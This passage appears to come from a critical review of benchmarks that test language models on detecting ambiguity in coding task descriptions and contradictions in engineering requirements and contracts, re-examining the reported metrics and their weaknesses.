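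Yang and colleagues started with the 164 tasks of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more thorough tests, and 1,140 harder tasks from a collection called BigCodeBench. They removed worked examples and code snippets from the descriptions. Three agents, all running on DeepSeek-V3, then processed each description once for each type of ambiguity:

1. The injecting agent rewrites the description to add one type of ambiguity while keeping the original intention as a possible reading.
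2. The judging agent scores the rewrite on its type, its plausibility in context and its naturalness, and sends it back if the score is too low. After five rounds, the best-scoring version goes forward anyway.
3. The explaining agent describes the plausible readings.

This produced 5,216 ambiguous variants. Three of the researchers reviewed 1,312 of them, which cover all of HumanEval+ and the first 164 BigCodeBench tasks. They checked that each variant had the right type of ambiguity, kept the original intention and allowed several plausible readings. They rewrote by hand any that failed. The work took over 246 person-hours, or about 11 minutes per variant.

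The other 3,904 variants, three quarters of the benchmark, had no detailed human check. They may include some that the judging agent never accepted.

The rewrites are almost the same length as the originals, but their wording is slightly more unusual. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose by 18% on HumanEval+ and by about 5% on BigCodeBench. A model could flag a rewrite for its strange wording without detecting that it has a second meaning, although this cue is much weaker than the false statements added in HumanEvalComm.

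### Tests that accept only one reading

Pass@1 is the chance that a single generated program passes all of a task's hidden tests. If a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them pass, its Pass@1 on that task is *c*/*n*, and the benchmark score is the average over all tasks.

The hidden tests come from the original tasks, so they accept only the original reading. In the original duplicates task, a correct program deletes every number that occurs more than once. Most programmers would probably take "remove duplicate occurrences" to mean keeping one copy of each number. A program that does this would satisfy Orchid's text but fail the tests. A fall in Pass@1 therefore partly measures how often a model's program implements a reading other than the one in the tests.

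Ambiguity usually lowers Pass@1 by much less than it would if every rewrite had two equally likely readings. In that case, a model that solved 80% of the clear tasks would solve about 40% of the ambiguous ones. The table gives Pass@1 on clear text and the average loss, in percentage points, over the four types of ambiguity.

| Model | HumanEval+, clear | Loss | BigCodeBench, checked, clear | Loss | BigCodeBench, unchecked, clear | Loss |
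| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | 33.7% | 4.2 | 6.2% | 1.2 | 5.7% | 0.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 69.2% | 5.6 | 42.8% | 2.2 | 44.7% | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.2% | 6.2 | 48.1% | 4.8 | 50.0% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 76.7% | 12.7 | 41.2% | 3.5 | 45.2% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4 | 72.7% | 7.8 | 45.2% | 29.3 | 47.6% | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.7% | 2.8 | 33.9% | 4.2 | 31.4% | 4.2 |

DeepSeek-V3 kept 92% of its HumanEval+ score. The models may have been good at guessing the intended reading, or many of the rewrites may still have pointed to it. Memorisation could also have helped. HumanEval has been public since 2021, and a model that recognises the digits task can supply the missing "odd" itself.

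### GPT-4 and the claim about advanced models

Yang and colleagues conclude that ambiguity hurts highly advanced models most, and they report an average loss of 7.2 points. Both results depend heavily on GPT-4's BigCodeBench scores. GPT-4 loses between 27 and 32 points on every type of ambiguity in both BigCodeBench subsets, while no other model loses more than about 10 on any type there. The other five models lose an average of 4.2 points across all three sets of tasks. That average includes an unusual 31.1-point loss for Claude 3.5 on the syntactic HumanEval+ variants, compared with 2.4 to 8.8 on the other types. Excluding that loss too lowers the average to 3.8.

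GPT-4's losses are suspiciously uniform. This is how they compare with the average of the other five models on the 976 unchecked tasks:

| Loss in Pass@1 (points) | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic | Vagueness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 28.38 | 26.94 | 32.35 | 28.67 |
| Average of the other five | 1.78 | 1.58 | 6.31 | 2.98 |
| Difference | 26.60 | 25.36 | 26.04 | 25.69 |

The difference is almost constant. GPT-4 seems to show the same modest effects as the other models, plus a loss of about 26 points regardless of the type of ambiguity. On the 164 checked BigCodeBench tasks, the difference varies slightly more, from 24 to 29 points.

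A fault in the experiment could easily produce this pattern. For example, GPT-4 might have received a different prompt in the ambiguous runs, or returned its code in a format that the scoring program couldn't read. Two other results also fit this explanation:

- **GPT-4's programs didn't become unusually inconsistent.** On the checked BigCodeBench tasks, disagreement among them rose by 9 points, the smallest rise among the four stronger models with published figures.
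- **Extra attempts didn't help.** If GPT-4 had been switching between readings, at least one of five attempts should often have matched the tests. But its losses were still 29 to 31 points when a single success in five was enough. This evidence is weaker, because DeepSeek-R1's loss on semantic ambiguity didn't shrink with more attempts either.

None of this proves there was an artefact. Rerunning GPT-4 on the clear and ambiguous texts in the same session would probably show whether there was one.

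Even if GPT-4's losses are real, they are poor evidence about advanced models, because GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and is the oldest of the six. DeepSeek-V3 has the highest clear-text score on all three sets and loses only 5 to 6 points. On BigCodeBench, CodeLlama, the weakest model, loses 16% to 19% of its clear-text score, while the others apart from GPT-4 lose 5% to 13% of theirs. That comparison is noisy because so few CodeLlama programs pass, but it doesn't support the claim that stronger models lose more.

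The newest of the six models in the study, DeepSeek-R1, dates from January 2025. Yang and colleagues describe their findings as applying to "current" systems, but developers had released several further generations by late 2026. R1 is also the only reasoning model in the study, and the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer may have lowered its scores, because it reasons at length before it writes code. On clear BigCodeBench tasks, it scored 14 to 19 points below DeepSeek-V3.

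The size of the losses and the ranking of the models could be quite different with newer models. But the problem with the hidden tests would remain, since even a perfect programmer can't tell which of two equally good readings the tests will accept.

### Programs that disagree

The conflict rate avoids that problem because it doesn't need a correct answer. Yang and colleagues have a model write several programs from the same description, then compare them in pairs. Two programs conflict if they give different outputs for the same input. If *C* of the pairs conflict and there are *n* programs, then:

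Conflict rate = *C* / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2)

Five programs make ten pairs. If three programs delete every copy of a duplicate and two keep the first copy, six pairs conflict and the rate is 60%. If all five handle duplicates the same way, the rate is 0%.

Programs also conflict because of ordinary bugs, so the conflict rate for ambiguous text means little without the rate for clear text. The table shows both, with the rate for clear text first. This part of the study doesn't include DeepSeek-R1.

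| Programs from | HumanEval+ | BigCodeBench, checked | BigCodeBench, unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% → 38.6% | 50.1% → 47.6% | 48.2% → 45.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 5.7% → 22.1% | 16.9% → 28.1% | 18.5% → 31.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% → 17.5% | 17.1% → 26.2% | 21.7% → 31.6% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% → 21.2% | 12.7% → 24.0% | 13.1% → 22.5% |
| GPT-4 | 14.1% → 28.3% | 22.8% → 31.4% | 24.7% → 35.3% |
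| All five together | 30.6% → 36.5% | 51.0% → 57.3% | 54.3% → 58.6% |

Yang and colleagues cite the 57.3% in the bottom row as evidence that models lack consensus on vague specifications. But the disagreement rate was 51.0% even for the clear versions, so ambiguity can account for only about 6 points. Repeated runs of one model provide better evidence. For the four stronger models, the rate was higher for the vague versions on all three sets. CodeLlama's was slightly lower on BigCodeBench, where so few of its programs work that bugs probably cause most of the disagreements.

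Yang and colleagues suggest that developers generate several programs and treat disagreement between them as a warning that the requirements need clarification. This looks most useful for simple tasks. Qwen's programs conflicted almost four times as often on ambiguous text as on clear text in HumanEval+, but only 1.7 times as often in the checked BigCodeBench tasks. If most of a developer's descriptions are clear, many of the warnings on harder tasks will come from bugs in the generated programs.

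Programs can also agree and all be wrong. If all five programs for the duplicates task wrongly keep the first copy, the conflict rate and Pass@1 are both 0%.

### Asking the models directly

In the final test, Yang and colleagues gave five models, excluding DeepSeek-R1, both clear and ambiguous descriptions and told them to judge whether each description was ambiguous. If a model said yes, it also had to identify the ambiguous part and offer ways to clarify it. GPT-4 then graded the answers on the four-level scale mentioned earlier. The lowest level is "unaware", followed by detection, which means reporting an ambiguity without its cause. Localization means identifying the ambiguous words, and tackling means also offering concrete options for resolving them.

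Here are the results for the human-checked variants, averaged over the four types. "Located" combines the top two levels.

| Model | HumanEval+: hit rate | Precision | Located | BigCodeBench: hit rate | Precision | Located |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 75% | 54% | 51% | 83% | 48% | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 | 97% | 51% | 62% | 99% | 50% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 55% | 53% | 90% | 51% | 45% |
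| Qwen-2.5-Coder | 87% | 52% | 52% | 89% | 56% | 41% |
| CodeLlama | 32% | 52% | 12% | 34% | 41% | 11% |

Claude 3.5 flagged almost every ambiguous description, including all 164 semantic and all 164 vague variants of the checked BigCodeBench tasks. But its precision was about 50%, so if the test contained equal numbers of ambiguous and clear descriptions, it must have flagged nearly all the clear ones too.

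Yang and colleagues interpret the low precision as showing that models regard most requirements as ambiguous. That is true of Claude but not of CodeLlama, which reported only about a third of the ambiguous descriptions and had similar precision on HumanEval+. Both models' reports are hardly better than guesses. Separating the models' ability to recognize ambiguity from their tendency to report it requires a further calculation.

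Models are weak at finding the cause of an ambiguity, but better than Yang and colleagues suggest. They report that localization rarely exceeds 23%, but they count each answer only at the highest level it reached. An answer that identified the ambiguous words and also offered options therefore counts under tackling, not localization. On the lexical HumanEval+ variants, 6.1% of Claude's answers count under localization and 59.8% under tackling, so Claude located the fault in about 66% of cases.

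The paper's description of Claude "detecting" 73.2% of the syntactic ambiguities on BigCodeBench has the same problem. Claude reported 98.1% of them, but it located the fault in only 25.0%. In the other 73.2%, it said the text was ambiguous but couldn't say why. This is a poor result, because a user would not know what to fix from most of those reports.

Yang and colleagues checked GPT-4's grading by comparing 50 of its judgements with human ones, and 48 (96%) agreed. The five models gave about 26,000 answers on the ambiguous variants alone, so 50 judgements are too few to show whether GPT-4 graded each model and level equally well, and GPT-4 also graded its own answers.

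### Rewrites that change the task

GPT-4 solved 72.7% of the clear HumanEval tasks in Orchid and 73.8% in the experiment by Larbi and colleagues. On the ambiguous versions, its score fell by 7.8 points in Orchid and by 39.0 points in the other experiment. The drops most likely differ because the two groups rewrote the tasks very differently.

Orchid's examples keep the function's name and arguments and change a few words. Larbi and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite descriptions much more freely. In their ambiguous version of a task to swap upper and lower case, letters that "normally stand tall now crouch", which is a riddle with one answer. Another version labelled ambiguous is a clear request to count the different letters in a word, ignoring case. These versions also leave out the function's name, so a correct program that uses a different name will fail if the tests call the function by its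 original name.

Such items remained after human review. Five reviewers rated 85% of the rewrites as natural and 93% as having the intended fault. Larbi and colleagues then corrected the rejected rewrites by hand until the reviewers accepted the whole set.

GPT-4's score fell 28.7 points on this dataset's incomplete HumanEval tasks and much further, to 6.7%, on the contradictory ones. In HumanEvalComm, by contrast, the older ChatGPT still solved over half of the contradictory problems.

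The example rewrites suggest why. One asks a function to return the length of a text "in string format" instead of as a number. Another asks for lowercase letters to become capitals while existing capitals stay as they are. Each rewrite describes a different task without contradicting itself, so a program can easily do what it asks, but that program then fails the original tests. HumanEvalComm's contradictory problems, by contrast, usually kept the correct description.

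On the contradictory HumanEval versions, 95% of GPT-4's programs ran without an error and 89% ran but gave wrong outputs, as one would expect if the model followed the new instructions. Some of the other contradictions are real, such as a request for the *n* smallest items that also says to return only one.

When Larbi and colleagues asked models to sort unclear descriptions by type of fault, most models did best on the contradictory ones and worst on the ambiguous ones. In HumanEvalComm, by contrast, ChatGPT asked most often about incomplete problems. Several of the contradictory rewrites add a clause with "but", which may make them easy to recognise.

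Larbi and colleagues also warn that memorization may explain part of the drop in pass rates. A model may have learned a task's original wording together with its solution, so any rewording can make the solution harder to recall. Testing models on an unambiguous paraphrase of each task would show how much of the drop comes from rewording alone.

### Inferring ambiguity from the programs

Instead of adding faults, Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, look for ambiguities that are already present in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, another collection of short Python tasks. They revised the paper in September 2025 under the title *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation*. Their tool, SpecFix, never asks a model whether a text is ambiguous. It works from the programs:

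1. A model writes 20 programs from the description and a set of test inputs.
2. SpecFix groups programs that give the same outputs on those inputs.
3. It measures how spread out the groups are and how many of the description's worked examples the programs satisfy.
4. If the programs disagree or fail an example, SpecFix selects the largest group that satisfies every example. If there is no such group, a model repairs a program until it does.
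5. A model then makes a small change to the description so that it fits the selected program and rules out the rejected ones. SpecFix repeats the process up to three times.

The measure of spread is semantic entropy. If *pᵢ* is the share of programs in group *i*, then:

Semantic entropy = −(*p₁* log *p₁* + *p₂* log *p₂* + …)

The entropy is 0 when all 20 programs behave alike. If 18 behave one way and 2 another, it is about 0.33 using natural logarithms. An earlier tool, ClarifyGPT, treats a description as ambiguous whenever the entropy is above 0, that is, whenever at least two programs differ.

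A case from Jia and colleagues shows why this isn't enough. A description says to delete "repeating" connections between points in a network, which raises the same question as Orchid's duplicates task. All 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs kept the first copy of each connection, so the entropy was 0. But the worked example showed that every copy of a repeated connection should be deleted. SpecFix detected the conflict with the example and added an instruction to keep only connections that appear exactly once. DeepSeek-V3 then got the task right.

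The examples also helped more than entropy in a wider test. On HumanEval+ with GPT-4o, SpecFix improved Pass@1 by 0.9% with entropy alone, 4.2% with the examples alone and 6.8% with both. Disagreement between programs is therefore a useful but incomplete signal, and a real request may not come with examples that reveal when the programs all misread it in the same way.

Across three models and both collections, SpecFix changed about 24% of the descriptions, and Pass@1 on those tasks rose by an average of 15 percentage points. Only about a third of the changes raised the pass rate, while about a tenth lowered it and the rest made no difference. Some of the changed descriptions may have had no important ambiguity, because programs can also disagree or fail an example when the model makes a mistake.

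Jia and colleagues also asked each model whether a description was ambiguous and had it rewrite those it judged ambiguous. GPT-4o rewrote 63% of the HumanEval+ descriptions and 83% of those in MBPP+, and the rewrites slightly lowered Pass@1 for every model on both collections.

The two methods often picked different texts. Of the 164 HumanEval+ descriptions, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote 56 when asked directly, and SpecFix changed 33 using the same model. Only 17 were in both groups, compared with about 11 expected by chance. A model's judgments of ambiguity are thus only loosely related to where its own programs go wrong, so a high score on one kind of test may be weak evidence of a high score on the other.

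SpecFix's results also raise doubts about Orchid's clear controls. In one original HumanEval description, the task is to check whether two words have "the same characters", and only the worked examples show that the number of times each letter appears doesn't matter. If the clear texts in Orchid's detection test also lacked their worked examples, a model that correctly called this one ambiguous would be scored as giving a false alarm.

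## Planted contradictions between requirements and in contracts

In HumanEvalComm's contradictory coding tasks, the conflicting statements are a few lines apart in one short description. A specification for a car or a medical device can contain hundreds of requirements, and the two that conflict may be in different documents. Companies rarely publish such specifications, so researchers usually plant the conflicts themselves. *CLASH* (Sami, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 46 studies of conflicting regulations, in which 87% of the conflict cases were synthetic.

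### Pairs of car requirements

*Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* (Volkenandt and Rumpe, 2026) started with 2,497 real German requirements for car components and kept 2,403 after cleaning. GPT-4o wrote two contradictory versions of each requirement, then paraphrased all three texts. Each paraphrase combined one to three kinds of change, such as a new sentence structure or different words.

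Volkenandt and Rumpe then formed three classes of 7,209 pairs each, 21,627 in total:

- **Entailment:** one requirement follows from the other. These pairs consist of a text and its paraphrase.
- **Contradiction:** the requirements conflict. These pairs combine an original or its paraphrase with a contradictory version.
- **Neutral:** the requirements are unrelated.

Based on manual inspection of the data, an estimated 1.4% of the contradiction labels and 0.7% of the entailment labels were wrong. The paper's sample contradiction is also doubtful. One text requires a design for a minimum oil temperature of −35 °C, and the other gives −25 °C. An engineer would want to know about the mismatch, but a part that works down to −35 °C also works at −25 °C, so one design could meet both requirements.

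The prompts were in English. One asked for the relationship directly, and the other told the model to reason step by step first. Volkenandt and Rumpe then used an optimiser (a program that searches for better prompts) to try to improve both, using 1,627 pairs they had set aside. The baselines were two much smaller models already trained on general sentence pairs. The table shows the results on the other 20,000 pairs. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, so it is high only when both are high.

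| Model and prompt | Accuracy | F1 on contradictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa (baseline) | 81.0% | 73.9% |
| RoBERTa (baseline) | 84.0% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 95.1% | 93.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, direct, optimised | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step, optimised | 97.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4o, direct | 97.4% | 96.8% |
| GPT-4o, direct, optimised | 97.3% | 96.4% |
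| GPT-4o, step by step | 96.2% | 95.6% |
| GPT-4o, step by step, optimised | 96.6% | 95.7% |

With a better prompt, GPT-4o mini performed almost as well as GPT-4o. Error rates were 40% to 75% higher on pairs with three or more paraphrasing changes than on pairs with fewer.

The test leaves out the non-contradictory pairs that are hardest to judge. Its neutral pairs come from unrelated requirements, and its only compatible pairs on the same subject are paraphrases. Real specifications contain many requirements that cover the same subject and differ without conflicting, such as a general rule and its exception.

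### What happens when conflicts are rare

A third of the pairs in this test are contradictions, but in a real specification the share is tiny. A specification with 500 requirements has 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs. Suppose ten of them conflict, and a detector finds all ten but has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will also report about 1,247 pairs that don't conflict, so an engineer would have to read about 125 reports for each real conflict.

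The general formula, where *h* is the hit rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *p* the share of pairs that conflict, is:

Precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same detector looks very different depending on *p*:

| Share of pairs that conflict | Precision if *h* = 100% and *f* = 1% |
| --- | --- |
| One in two | 99% |
| One in three | 98% |
| One in a hundred | 50% |
| Ten in 124,750 | 0.8% |

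The detector would need a false alarm rate of about 0.008%, or one in 12,500, for half of its reports on the 500 requirements to be real. GPT-4o's rate was far higher. Volkenandt and Rumpe don't give it, but their other scores imply that GPT-4o classed about 1% to 5% of the unrelated pairs as contradictions or entailments.

Conflicts are even more common in some datasets. *Towards Energy-aware Requirements Dependency Classification* (2026) tests retrieval on four datasets in which every requirement conflicts with exactly one other, so a search tool is never tested on a requirement that has no conflict.

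Sami and colleagues worked at a more realistic scale. They planted 100 contradictions in a local government's personnel policies, for example by moving a deadline or giving final approval to a different official. The policies contain 1,755 clauses and therefore over 1.5 million pairs of clauses. Two models that read whole documents and listed the contradictions within them had hit rates above 90% but precision below 14%.

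CLASH, the method that Sami and colleagues propose, narrows the search first:

1. For each clause, it retrieves the 25 clauses that best match the clause itself and an invented contradiction of it. This leaves about 31,000 pairs.
2. GPT-5 mini keeps any pair that might conflict. It kept 490, including 92 of the 100 planted ones.
3. A stronger model reads each remaining pair with the five clauses before and after each statement.

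In the last step, GPT-5.1 was given the surrounding clauses and confirmed 76 of the planted contradictions, with 5 false alarms. Without those clauses, it confirmed 81, with 29 false alarms. The context reduces false alarms because an exception often comes right after the rule it limits.

The count of 5 false alarms is probably too low. A planted clause can also contradict clauses other than its intended partner, so Sami and colleagues excluded any unmatched report in which either clause closely resembled one from a planted pair. Of the 490 candidates, 92 were planted pairs, 214 counted as false alarms and 184 were excluded. Some of the excluded candidates may be real contradictions created by the planted clauses, but others may be false alarms.

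The method was much less precise on documents with no planted contradictions. Sami and colleagues ran it on 2,449 clauses of the US Defense Department's civilian personnel rules, which make almost 3 million pairs. It flagged 30 candidates, of which only two passed a vote by four models and a manual check. In one, a volume of the rules puts people on a reemployment list ahead of military spouses, while another volume requires managers to choose the spouse if he or she is among the best qualified. Finding two such conflicts among 3 million pairs is useful, but precision was only 7%, compared with 94% on planted contradictions.

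In *Automating the Detection of Requirement Dependencies Using Large Language Models*, Darif, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the much newer GPT-5.4 on conflicts that nobody had planted. Their 929 labelled pairs of requirements from four car systems include only 16 conflicts, even though most of the pairs were chosen for their similarity. In one conflict, the system must not give the driver more than 3 alerts in 10 minutes, but must report any malfunction within 5 seconds. These requirements clash only if several malfunctions occur in quick succession.

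On a headlight system with ten conflicts, GPT-5.4's hit rate was 30%, rising to 60% when the prompt included similar pairs with their labels. These figures aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's, because Darif and colleagues count two requirements as conflicting if meeting one merely restricts the other. The model also had to choose between several kinds of relationship, and the human labellers agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.50). But the gap suggests that a high score on planted contradictions is little evidence of how well a model detects conflicts that depend on circumstances.

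### Contracts altered in ten ways

*Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLAUSE, which tests whether models can find faults planted in contracts. Its 7,514 altered contracts contain 23,955 alterations in total and are based on roughly 1,100 originals from two collections, CUAD (commercial contracts) and ContractNLI (mostly non-disclosure agreements).

There are five types of alteration. Each comes in an "in-text" form, meant to clash with another part of the contract, and a "legal" form, meant to clash with a law.

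| Type | What changes |
| --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Wording becomes vague or open to several readings |
| Omission | Necessary information disappears |
| Misaligned terminology | A term no longer has one consistent meaning |
| Structural flaw | The order or the cross-references break |
| Inconsistency | Two sections make incompatible statements |

Many of the ten combinations that Roy Choudhury and colleagues call contradictions are not contradictions in the strict sense. In one of their examples of a legal ambiguity, the altered contract says that employees "shall be encouraged to take meal breaks", where the original promised the breaks required by law. An employer could comply with both the altered contract and the law by providing every required break.

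Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the alterations while playing roles such as compliance officer. For legal contradictions, it also had to cite the law and link to its text. Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the relevant law or clauses, then judged whether each contradiction was strong and meaningful, and only those that got a "yes" stayed in the benchmark.

Three language-technology researchers checked a sample of the alterations and accepted 98.58% of them. A legal expert confirmed that the categories were relevant to real work but did not take part in this check. The sample's size is unclear because Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe it as both 25% of the dataset and 13,275 alterations, but 25% of the dataset's 23,955 alterations is about 6,000.

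The first task was to say whether a contract contained any discrepancies. Roy Choudhury and colleagues don't report false alarm rates, but we can work them out from the accuracy, precision and hit rate. Here are the results for in-text inconsistencies in CUAD contracts:

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" on altered contracts | "Yes" on originals (derived) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.5% | 51.7% | about 83% |
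| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 53.4% | 80.5% | about 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.1% | 90.1% | about 95% |
| Llama 3.3 | 39.9% | 68.8% | about 89% |

Roy Choudhury and colleagues rank Gemini 2.5 Flash first because it has the highest F1 scores on most CUAD categories, usually around 63%. But answering "yes" for every contract would give an F1 of 67% on a test where half the contracts are altered, and no model reached 67% on any of the ten CUAD categories.

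Three of the four models flagged the originals more often than the altered versions. Faults already in the originals can't explain this, because the altered versions should still contain most of them. A difference in length or format between the two groups could have caused it. Until someone finds the cause, these scores are poor evidence of whether the models can detect the planted faults.

In the second task, the models had to classify each contract as having an in-text contradiction, a legal contradiction or none. They saw only altered contracts, so "none" was never the right answer, and guessing between the other two would be right about 50% of the time. Accuracy on CUAD was between 47% and 64%.

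The third task was to find the faulty passages and explain them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the explanations from 0 to 5. Average scores ranged from 3.5 to 4.4 for clarity, but only from 1.4 to 2.6 for completeness. Even the best model identified the right law less than 14% of the time. Adding a worked example to the prompt led to fewer missed faults but more extra reports, which could simply mean that the models had a lower threshold for reporting faults.

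GPT-4o's results on ContraDoc, another collection, are easier to interpret. Each faulty document in ContraDoc has one sentence that contradicts the rest. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-4o flagged about 79% of the faulty documents and 30% of the sound ones. It could tell them apart, but much less reliably than it classified the car requirements, where it received the two relevant statements side by side.

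### Traces of the model that wrote the fault

GPT-4o wrote the contradictions between car requirements and also got the highest score for finding them. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote CLAUSE's alterations, and the passages it picked out matched them more closely than those picked out by any other model tested, including the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both models may have been good at the task, but a model might also find its own contradictions easier to spot because it tends to change the same kinds of detail in the same way. Researchers could check this by having models from several companies write faults and then testing every model on all of them.

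A detector can also find a planted fault by recognising model-written wording. Volkenandt and Rumpe partly avoided this problem because GPT-4o also wrote the paraphrases in their entailment pairs, so its style alone doesn't identify a contradiction. In CLAUSE, only the altered contracts contain passages written by Gemini, so a detector could in principle use the style as a clue.

*Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an audit of 50 contradictions that GPT-4.1 wrote for a benchmark of automated peer review. Only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated, but the paper warns that such contradictions may still not resemble genuine mistakes.

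Real contradictions often arise because different people revise different documents. In the university regulations that Sami and colleagues searched, one policy tells staff to report discrimination on the "Equal Opportunity Report Form", and another names the "Equal Opportunity Compliance Inquiry Form". A model asked to contradict the first policy would more likely forbid the report or change its deadline.

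### Conflicts among three or more statements

Volkenandt and Rumpe left out conflicts that appear only when three requirements come together. Here is a simple example:

1. When the alarm sounds, the pump stops.
2. While someone changes the filter, the alarm sounds.
3. While someone changes the filter, the pump runs.

Any two of these three requirements are compatible, but any change to the filter breaks at least one of them, so a tool that compares only pairs will never find the conflict. Checking every group of three takes a lot of computation, because 500 requirements form about 20.7 million such groups.

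A solver can check all the requirements together. It is a program that takes logical and numerical statements and either finds values that make them all true or proves that none exist. Someone first has to translate the requirements into logic, but language models can now do much of the translation.

Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, combine the two in a system called VERIMED. They applied it to 64 safety requirements for a hemodialysis machine, which cleans the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated the requirements using a fixed list of 85 variables, such as temperatures and whether an alarm is active. The solver then ran four checks:

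- **Consistency:** can all the requirements hold at once?
- **Vacuousness:** is there a requirement whose trigger can never occur, given basic facts such as that flow rates aren't negative?
- **Violatability:** could the machine break each requirement?
- **Redundancy:** do the other requirements already guarantee this one?

The set was consistent, but two requirements were redundant. One requires an alarm when the pressure in a vein line falls below its lower limit. Under the other, the pressure is always at least 22.5 mmHg away from that limit, which was translated as above it. If the pressure always stays above the limit, the alarm can never go off. An engineer would need to check whether the second requirement is a guarantee.

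These four checks would miss the filter conflict. All three statements hold as long as nobody changes the filter, each trigger is possible on its own, and no statement follows from the other two. The solver would find the conflict only if someone asked whether a filter change is possible while all three hold. Rules for AI models can also contain such conflicts, since two principles may clash only in certain situations.

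Hall and Eiers encountered the same limit in a test with planted faults. They replaced each requirement, one at a time, with a faulty version. One version called for the opposite of the correct response when the dialysis fluid was colder than 33 °C. All 64 resulting sets of requirements were still consistent. VERIMED detected 63 of the faults, but only by comparing each faulty requirement with the correct one, which a real user wouldn't have.

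### Agreement between translations

VERIMED also looks for ambiguity by having the model translate each requirement five times. Two translations agree if the solver finds no situation that one allows and the other forbids. If the solver finds such a situation, VERIMED shows it to the model, which rewrites the requirement, and the process repeats until the translations agree.

The system flagged 12 of the 64 requirements. Two of them set how much air should count as a detection, with a limit of 0.2 mL for blood flows of "0 to 200 mL/min" and 0.3 mL for "200 to 400 mL/min". If both ranges include 200, the limits contradict each other at that flow, and if neither does, no limit applies there. The rewritten text puts 200 in the lower range.

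After the rewriting, VERIMED flagged none of the requirements, and Hall and Eiers report that agreement between translations rose from 44% to 100%. The 44% is hard to interpret because the 52 initially unflagged requirements each had only one distinct translation, so agreement across all 64 should have been at least 81%. The paper also lists 14 distinct translations for one requirement, which is impossible with only five attempts. The published confidence intervals imply about 1,800 comparisons before the rewriting but 640 after. The drop from 12 flagged requirements to none is a safer measure of the change.

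But even that drop shows only that the new texts are easier to translate consistently. The system rewrites a requirement until its translations agree, and a rewrite can make them agree by changing what the requirement means. The requirement with 14 translations says that a pump delivers anticoagulant (a drug that stops blood from clotting) at "the set rate or set volume". The new version says "exactly the set rate" and leaves out the volume. All the translations now agree, but the machine may have lost a mode that its designers wanted. Another requirement says that the blood pump cannot be started after a certain step, and the new version adds that it cannot keep running either.

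Like the programs in Jia and colleagues' experiment, translations can agree from the start and all be wrong, because the same model produces them using the same list of variables. Hall and Eiers acknowledge that they don't directly measure whether a translation matches what the requirement's writers meant. VERIMED shows the final text to the user for correction.

Matei, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling*, use outside evidence to choose between readings of a policy. They had GPT-5.1 turn a Japanese city's policy on diabetic kidney disease into 100 executable flowcharts, then ran them all on the same simulated patients. Some flowcharts admitted only patients who had both a diabetes record and certain test results, while others admitted patients with either. To choose between such readings, the system uses an official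 Tokyo programme to keep the disease from getting worse, and each rewrite must cite a supporting passage. Matei and colleagues still treat agreement between the flowcharts as a sign of reliability, not proof that they match the policy's intended meaning. The Tokyo document can make a reading more plausible, but only the officials who wrote the city's policy can confirm which patients they meant to include.

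## An audit of engineering requirements against expert judgement

If the faults in a specification weren't planted, someone has to decide where they are. *MARQ* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) builds on an audit that the same team published in September 2026. The audit tested ten OpenAI and Anthropic models on human-written requirements, ran each model 100 times, and used three engineers' judgement as the answer key.

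### Thirteen requirements and nine categories

The main set has 13 requirements for a robotic arm that moves a weight around on the International Space Station. They come from a NASA design competition. A second set has 20 requirements for a machine that fetches books for people in wheelchairs. Engineering students with no training in the subject wrote them in 20 minutes.

The models had to check each requirement against nine categories. Seven are quality criteria from INCOSE, the professional body for systems engineers, and the other two are "no issues" and "unsure of category". The team left out INCOSE's feasibility and verifiability criteria because the background documents contained too little information to assess them.

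Three members of the team, two of them with decades of experience, independently judged every requirement. They then met to discuss their differences and agreed on one answer for each combination of requirement and category. The 13 requirements and nine categories make 117 combinations, and the evaluators marked 30 of them (about 26%) as faulty.

The audit doesn't list the faults by category, but its published rates fit only certain counts, and the follow-up confirms several of them. The last two columns show the median results for Claude Opus 4.7, the only model with published results by category.

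| Category | Question | Faulty cells | Faults found | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Necessary | Does anyone need this? | 1 | 0 | 2 of 12 |
| Appropriate | Is the level of detail right? | 2 | 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Unambiguous | Is there only one reading? | 4 | 2 | 3 of 9 |
| Complete | Is all the needed information there? | 2 | 1 | 1 of 11 |
| Singular | Does it state only one thing? | 2 | 1 | 2 of 11 |
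| Correct | Does it match the need behind it? | 9 | 1 | 0 of 4 |
| Conforming | Does it follow the style guide? | 10 | 5 | 2 of 3 |
| No issues | – | 0 | – | 1 of 13 |
| Unsure | – | 0 | – | 0 of 13 |

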